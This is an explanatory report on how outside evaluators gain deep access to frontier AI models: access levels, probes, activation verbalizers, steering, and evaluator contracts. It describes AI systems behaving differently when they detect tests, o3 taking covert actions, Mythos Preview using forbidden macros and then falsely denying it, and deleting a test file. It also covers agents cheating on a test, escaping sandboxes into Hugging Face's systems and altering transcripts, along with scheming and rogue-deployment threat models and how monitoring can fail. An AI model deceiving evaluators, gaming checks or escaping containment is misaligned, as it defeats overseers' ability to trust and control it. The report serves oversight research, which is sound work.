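# Incentives for giving outsiders deep access to AI models

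## What is deep access to an AI model, and who wants it?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and their employees know far more about the models than outsiders do. Outsiders who want to judge whether a model is safe mostly have to work with what a paying customer could see. Deep access means also letting them see the model's inner workings, the company's unpublished records of how it trained and tested the model, or both. Developers have rarely granted deep access, and when they have, it has usually been partial.

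In early 2024, Google DeepMind let some outside groups test its Gemini 1.5 Pro model for dangerous capabilities before release. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog about the safety practices of AI companies, the testers got a version that had already gone through safety training. They could not train it further and could do little more than chat with it. When a model refuses to answer a dangerous question under these conditions, testers cannot easily tell whether it also lacks the knowledge to answer.

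In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give another kind of outsider access to its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying how models work inside, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Other assessors will see training data and source code and talk to the engineers involved. An evaluator with both kinds of access could look inside the model for traces of the missing knowledge and ask the people who trained it what they had tried to remove.

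### The parts of a model

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every token that could come next. The weights are the fixed numbers used in that arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Activations are the temporary numbers the calculation produces while processing a particular input. Researchers can sometimes use them to work out what the model is representing, such as whether it treats a statement as a lie.

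A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the model's error on an example, would change if each weight changed slightly. Developers train a model by computing gradients and adjusting the weights slightly to lower the error. A tester can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, which works better than guessing. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Testers want to fine-tune models because safety training may teach a model to refuse a request without removing its ability to carry it out, and further training can reveal that ability.

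The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, is different in kind because it is text. Developers often hide the raw version from users but sometimes share it with evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared it with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The scores at the end of the calculation, called logits, are the first thing a tester gains by going beyond chat. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then at the ordinary setting the model picks that token with probability

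$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and a user sees only the token that came up. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the logarithms of these probabilities can add them up along the tokens of that answer and get the figure of one in 10,000 from a single pass. This works only for answers the tester has thought to write down, so it does not replace open-ended searching, but it takes much of the luck out of measuring a rare behaviour.

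### Black, grey and white boxes, and what lies outside them

The usual names for degrees of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies them to AI audits. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. That restriction matters a great deal to developers worried about theft, and it does little to limit most tests.

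Their more lasting contribution was probably a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about the model rather than to the model itself. It covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. An evaluator who has all of a model's weights may still not know where to start looking. If the developer discloses how much hazardous biology got past its data filters, the evaluator knows which questions to ask first. At the time, as far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public sources, the voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had involved black-box access and very little information beyond published summaries.

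Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access in slightly different places. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box. Later authors classify ordinary fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, and count fine-tuning as white-box only when the evaluator also chooses the mathematical objective used in training. Companies that advertise "grey-box access" may therefore be offering quite different things, depending on whose definitions they follow. Deep access includes grey-box access, white-box access, substantial non-public information, and any combination of these.

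### Levels of access

Vague terms for access became a practical problem once regulators began to use them. Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to clarify this in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by dividing access into model access, model information and time.

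Charnock and colleagues grade model access on the scale from black-box to white-box. They sort information into four groups (training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal test results, and safety measures) and grade disclosure in each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure can be a bare assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Comprehensive disclosure means full reports and transcripts. Time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. They combine model access, information and time into three levels, and match each level to one of the standards that the EU Code mentions.

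| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw chain of thought, versions saved during training, and versions without safety training | The model's standing instructions, topics kept out of the training data, assurances about internal tests, a description of the safety filters | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
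| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds methods of internal tests and details of tools and settings | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and the filters themselves | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

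Testing of OpenAI's o3 model is an example of the first level, at least in terms of access to the model itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, and said they had received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) as well as the versions it was considering for launch. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes much the same approach for GPT-5. Evaluators have often had less time than even this level calls for. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

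For the second level, AL2, they point to work on safety classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of these filters, with notes on their design, their known weaknesses and the scores they assigned. To define the state of the art, Charnock and colleagues combined this work with fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling, which developers had offered at various times since 2022. AL2 requires no more disclosure of training data than AL1 does, because no developer appeared to have disclosed more. Charnock and colleagues still judge the whole level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

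The third level had no real example when they wrote. Researchers had shown what white-box methods could find in openly released models, but no external evaluator had tried them on a closed model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is now the closest example on the model side.

A developer can only partly make up for limited access on one dimension by giving more on another. Token probabilities let an evaluator reach a firm result from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But Charnock and colleagues argue that a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off) would remain very hard to find through chat alone, even for an evaluator who had the entire training set. Similarly, a large collection of documents is of little use to someone who has five days to read it.

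The levels also leave out access to the company itself, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for testing the dangerous capabilities of one model, usually before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and depend as much on the procedures around the model as on the model. To judge those risks, an evaluator has to look at the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks for governance records, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 was largely of this sort. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data,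 staffing figures and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models. That access can reasonably be called deep, but it fits none of the three levels.

### Who asks, and what they want it for

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce want to reach their own conclusions about risk and publish them, so an agreement that forbids publication defeats most of the purpose of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce is taking no payment. Its staff will read raw chains of thought and review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation. These evaluators also want their methods to keep working. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, and calls for access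 to at least activations, fine-tuning and raw chains of thought. It also proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they do not need it.

Government institutes have some of the same questions as other outsiders but use the answers differently. They want early warning of new dangers, and a government that plans to buy a model for high-stakes work needs to know whether the model is reliable. An institute can brief officials without publishing anything, so it can accept secrecy that would severely hamper a non-profit. The developer has to consider that it may be showing its weaknesses to a future regulator or customer.

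Academic researchers often want general findings about how models work, rather than findings about a particular release, and they want other people to be able to check them. Stable access is important for this because nobody can replicate an experiment on a model that the company has since replaced. AI Lab Watch suggested in 2024 that companies could easily let safety researchers fine-tune their models. More speculatively, it suggested that researchers who study model internals could send in their code, and the company would run it on the private model and return the results. Academics probably have the least to offer of any group in the week when a developer decides whether to launch a model.

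Commercial auditors sell assurance that a developer's claims are true. Brundage and colleagues imagine a market of for-profit and non-profit auditors who check these claims on behalf of users, investors, insurers and governments, much as accountants check financial statements. The consulting firm Accenture already works with Anthropic as an evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Auditors may be lenient because they want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urge work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company they examine. Some commercial work is not really aimed at the public. The main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

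Rival developers also want to know how a model was built, and they could benefit from deep access even if only others have it. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. A detailed public report could spread it faster. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers.

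Apart from rivals, who may profit from a leak, everyone on this list needs the developer's consent. Under Transluce's terms, staff may request more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Brundage and colleagues describe a general pattern of bespoke contracts, mostly out of public view, that give the developer substantial influence over the timing and scope of an assessment and over what the assessor may publish. The EU Code limits this influence, but only for companies that sign it, and the word "appropriate" leaves them a good deal of discretion. So an evaluator mostly gets access when the developer expects to be better off for granting it. The developer has to weigh its own staff time and risk of leaks against benefits that go largely to other people.

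## What do a model's internals reveal that its answers do not?

Deep access to a model is easier to justify if it reveals things that testing its answers alone would miss. The best-studied example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Testers who read only the answers have to assume that the model behaves roughly the same way with them as it will with real users, but a model that can detect a test may behave differently during one.

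A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. If a model writes working malware during a test, the tester has learned that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the model may be honest or may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly, and its answers look the same either way. Tests for deception are affected most, because a deceptive model has the most to gain from behaving well when someone is checking. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested does not help much, because the question itself suggests a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*.

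In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. That seems too strong for the malware case, but it is a sensible working rule for deception. The evidence for it comes from people who could do more than read the model's answers.

### Editing the chain of thought

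Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that a scenario looks like a test. According to Apollo Research, developers have reported this in the system cards (documents published alongside new models) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Counting these remarks does not show whether recognizing a possible test changes a model's behavior.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to see whether reasoning about being tested affected how often it took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. According to Apollo Research, removing this reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The starting rates differ, presumably because the removals were made in runs where o3's reasoning mentioned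 being tested, and the insertions in runs where it did not. If so, removing the reasoning raised the rate to about that of the runs that never had it, and inserting it had roughly half as large an effect.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of its test runs, and misbehaves at rate $r_s$ in those runs and $r_u$ in the rest. The tester then measures

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_u$$

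With $r_s$ at 13.2 percent and $r_u$ at 24.2 percent, a test that makes the model suspicious half the time gives a rate of 18.7 percent. A test that always makes it suspicious gives 13.2 percent, although the rate in the same situations in real use would be about 24 percent. A new model can therefore score better than the last one just by recognizing tests more often. A black-box tester sees only $r_{\text{test}}$, so they cannot distinguish this from a real improvement.

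Testers can edit a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down, and models may be doing less of that. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. He also notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that competition may push developers towards designs that give up human-readable reasoning altogether. If that happens, testers will have to look for the same information in the models' activations.

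### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and gives a verdict on one question. Nguyen and colleagues built probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly released model from Meta. Their most useful probe started from pairs of prompts that asked the model whether it was in a test. The two prompts in a pair were identical except that one ended with the answer yes and the other with no. The researchers ran both through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, averaged them over each group and subtracted:

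$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{real}}$$

The result, scaled to a standard length, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens, they measured how far each token's activation $h_t$ pointed along that direction and took the average:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x)\cdot v$$

A cut-off then sorts prompts into test-like and real. Nguyen and colleagues made 480 probes this way, one for each combination of the model's 80 layers and six sets of training prompts, and kept the best probe from each set.

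Given one random test prompt and one random real prompt, the chosen probe ranked the two correctly about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A random direction scored 52 percent, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 58. A probe trained only on the difference between yes and no, without any question about tests, scored 68. So part of the result comes from something cruder than awareness of a test, though apparently not all of it.

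Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four existing sets of prompts for studying deception. It classed every prompt in a set about insider trading as test-like, along with 94 percent of a set about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 81 percent of a role-playing set, and 37 percent of a set called AI Liar. They suspect that AI Liar's share was lower because its prompts are shorter and closer to real situations. Even if the probe is imperfect, a test designer could use its scores to find and rewrite the least convincing scenarios.

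The probe scored real users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems, and it tended to do the same for prompts with more formatting. It may be picking up only that a prompt looks like a benchmark, not that the model thinks someone is testing it. The experiment also does not show that the model behaves differently when the score is high.

### Turning activations into text

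Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. In May 2026 Anthropic published a more open-ended method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description of it, $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

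$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text alone, the text must carry much of the information that was in it. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect recovery, the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

That formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the passages that produced the activations, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They tested whether the descriptions mean anything by changing them. When given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions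 back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts.

Researchers also used the method to find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model already represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. An outsider with access to the activations and not the training data could have formed the same hypothesis but not confirmed it.

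Anthropic used the verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it assessed in 2026, to look for unstated suspicion that it was being tested. In one conversation, a simulated user hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model replied with care and offered crisis lines, and in its written reasoning it treated the user as a person in distress. But the verbalizer's text for the same moment described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

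The unit of Anthropic's count was a single turn in these automated audit conversations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, gives the full breakdown:

| What Anthropic found in the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the written text only | 0.8% |
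| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Apollo Research cites the 6.5 and 0.8 percent as evidence that reading the chain of thought misses most evaluation awareness. The figures support that, and the true share of unspoken awareness could be well above 6.5 percent, because the unclear cases in the table outnumber all the clear ones combined. However, the model voiced awareness in 1.1 percent of turns, and only 0.3 percent of turns had both voiced awareness and a clear sign in the activations. By this count the internal method missed most of the cases a reader could find in the text, so evaluators would want both methods.

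Nobody has independent access to what a model takes its situation to be, so such readings can't be checked against the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings move in the expected direction. They find more awareness in tests than in real conversations, and less in tests rewritten to be more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on their work, reports signs of awareness on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and on under 1 percent of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

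Unspoken reasoning during training may matter more for safety than unspoken suspicion in a test. Anthropic describes a task in which Mythos Preview was not allowed to use macros. It used them anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's text referred to a marker meant for "potential checkers". In another task, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to change, and the verbalizer produced text about grading on roughly a tenth of the tokens. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour. Its later system card for Mythos 5 similarly reports that when the model takes reckless or destructive steps to finish a job, its activations indicate that it represents those steps as transgressions.

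### Steering

Reading activations can show that a model suspects a test. To learn how it would behave without the suspicion, researchers can subtract the relevant direction from the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Researchers can get the direction $v$ from the same kind of paired prompts they use to make a probe.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended). Anthropic's existing tests found such behaviour in 0 percent of cases, and a tester who could see only the model's answers would have reported the same rate. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction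 for evaluation awareness from the model's internal activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

The results for Mythos Preview were much milder. Anthropic took an early version of the model and subtracted directions for being in a test, having its output monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each at about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, roughly the most it could subtract before the model produced garbled text. As a control, it did the same with directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with human misuse but had little effect on deception, for which no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

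Suppressing awareness therefore overturned a reassuring result in one model and largely upheld it in the other, and nobody could have predicted which from the answers alone. Neither adjusted figure is the true rate of misbehaviour in real use, because steering removes only part of the awareness. Steering a model's activations can also change its behaviour for unrelated reasons, which is why the random controls matter.

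Apollo Research calls for equal access, under which outside evaluators should be able to suppress a model's evaluation awareness wherever the developer's own testers do. The developer could give evaluators a switch for this without showing them the model's activations, but they would then have to trust the developer that the switch worked as intended.

### How far to trust the tools

The verbalizer invents details, such as a king whom a passage about a royal dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these inventions usually fit the passage's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They look for repeated themes in the output and then for other evidence. This method suits an investigator with several weeks much better than it suits an automatic alarm.

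Different tools can also give conflicting results. When Mythos Preview deleted the test file, Anthropic also applied an older method, which breaks activations down into a fixed list of features. That method detected a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for thinking about a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its signal lasted for so many tokens, and it attributed the conflict to gaps in the list of features. Anthropic may well be right, but a sceptical regulator would want more evidence before trusting one tool over the other.

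In December 2026, Lindsey described the priorities of the Anthropic team that developed many of these methods. He reports that monitors the company runs in production now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He adds that the team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team was more pessimistic a year earlier. It found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps in complicated environments (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

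The evidence has another weakness that better tools would not fix. Apart from the o3 experiment, every result here on a closed model comes from Anthropic studying its own models. Anthropic chose the audit scenarios, the strength of the steering and the rule for what counted as unclear. An outside evaluator with the same access might have chosen differently, which is a decent argument for granting that access even while the tools are immature.

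### Problems that arise before the final version

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, the year's best-known failure of control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 agents had used a shared message board to try to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack to get the answers. Henry notes that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production. Nobody would have sent it to outside testers for a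 pre-release check.

The warning signs were in the company's records. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May. OpenAI later wrote that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. An evaluator who read every activation in the model could still have missed that this monitoring was off.

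Internals might have helped investigators afterwards. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful alterations. Activations would have provided a second source of evidence where the transcripts were doubtful. But the investigators could not run the model, and as Henry observes, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations.

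Apollo Research also worries about worse outcomes of internal use, such as a misaligned model setting up unauthorised copies of itself or tampering with the training of its successor. The chance of stopping the model depends partly on whether the company monitors every internal use and on how staff respond to an alarm.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a separate reason to examine models earlier in training, which is that a model might scheme, meaning that it pursues goals of its own and hides this from its developer. A scheming model can escape detection only if it is careful enough never to misbehave visibly under effective oversight and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Training may bring about both conditions by the end, but a version saved halfway through might still scheme clumsily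 or reason about scheming in plain words.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test those intermediate versions, inspect training data and records of the model's behaviour during training, and review the developer's decisions along the way. A developer might see alarming reasoning, add some training examples with nicer reasoning, and carry on. Each such repair may be reasonable, but after enough of them the developer has in effect trained the model to write reassuring reasoning, perhaps without noticing. Outsiders could see this much more easily in a log of the repairs than in the finished model.

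How strong the case is for testing intermediate versions depends on whether scheming is easier to see during training, and Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about that. Nobody has yet caught a model in sustained scheming outside an experiment, so nobody knows what a good test for it looks like. Scheming could also stay hidden at every stage. The case for inspecting the developer's repairs seems stronger because, even if the model never schemes, readers of a chain of thought need to know how much the developer has worked on its appearance.

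### Matching the access to the question

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to support about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's means of aligning and controlling it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would notice if a model reasoned about it.

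Most claims about training and internal use have to rest on information from the company. Evaluators need the training data, the log of repairs, the transcripts of internal use and an account of which uses the monitors covered. Activations can help evaluators decide where to look, as they did with the Russian answers, but they are a poor record of what happened in a company over several months.

Internals matter most for the claim about tests, since a clean result on a deception test means little if the model may have recognised the test. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested is only one remedy. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the research, also lists making tests resemble real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. Evaluators can make tests realistic only if they have information about how people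 use the model, and only the developer can limit what the model learns in training. Checking the claim about noticing subversive reasoning requires both kinds of access, because someone must confirm that the written reasoning reflects what the model is computing and that the monitor is switched on.

Many safety questions can be answered without interpreting a model's activations or reading the company's files. An evaluator with ordinary access can find out how often a model gives wrong medical advice, whether its filters stop common kinds of misuse, and whether it can already carry out a particular cyberattack. If the attack succeeds, the model has the capability. If it fails, the evaluator may still need to fine-tune the model or test a version without safety training to rule out a mere refusal, which requires much more than chat access.

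## What access have developers granted so far, and on what terms?

Developers first gave outsiders brief access to nearly finished models before release. Since late 2025, a few evaluators have also read internal records and questioned staff, and since October 2026 some have worked inside the companies. The contracts have also changed, and they matter as much as the access because they determine how much evaluators can tell others about what they see.

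### Short tests before release

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that testers of GPT-5 got early versions of the model and some of the company's own results. Groups working on biological and cyber dangers tested the model with and without its safety measures, and several others read its raw chain of thought to look for sandbagging or scheming.

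Outside evaluators often had to work fast. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, and said it would expect higher scores with more effort at drawing out the models' abilities. Charnock and colleagues noted that some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Testers in a hurry are more likely to miss an ability the model has than to find one it lacks, so short tests tend to make models look safer than they are.

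OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with these testers in November 2025. Testers could use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI had to approve every publication in writing. The contracts made their own terms confidential, along with unreleased models, saved versions of those models and everything they produced. If a tester found that an early version deceived its users, OpenAI's release of a corrected version would not free the tester to publish the finding, because the early version would remain unreleased. OpenAI offered all its assessors payment or free use of its models, which some declined, and says that no payment depended on the results.

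In at least one well-documented case, the redactions were small. Sato, a METR staff member, said that METR had redacted details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report from its 2025 report on GPT-5. Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

OpenAI has also had outsiders check its methods instead of testing the model themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups could have repeated such a large experiment. METR and others spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

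### Reviewing the developer's own argument

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot "sabotage risk report", which assessed the danger that its models might work against the people in charge of them. METR published a review of the report that October. For the review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see.

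METR's task here was to judge the developer's written argument that the risk was low, rather than to test a model before launch. In March 2026 METR (2026) did the same for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. It reviewed both the 11 February version and a revised one it received on 3 March, and promised to update its review if changes in the final public text affected its opinion.

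In the next review, in May, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The report also drew on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

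### The pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a single assessment of whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and disclosed non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

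METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report therefore omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

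Any company could also have left the pilot silently until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could see what METR had found before deciding whether to stay. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. The pilot is therefore good evidence about these four companies but weaker evidence about the industry, since companies with the most to hide could have left unnoticed.

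### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if the others did not. Anthropic promised "ongoing, employee-like access", according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators are to verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them.

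Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started by giving access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six team members received company equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions.

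SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and Accenture also evaluate for Anthropic, but with less access and more limited rights to publish. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate.

Amodei compared the embedded team to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits the team's working arrangement better than its authority. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, but Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge does not require it to keep METR as the evaluator.

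### METR's assessment of research acceleration

The most extensive use of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to find out how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing part of the research. If AI is already speeding up its own development, governments and the public may have less time to respond than they think. Most of the evidence on whether this is happening is inside the companies.

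Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people working from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it. The list includes measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used in each, scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees. That date matters because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it, or without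 ever being released. METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR received more than it had expected.

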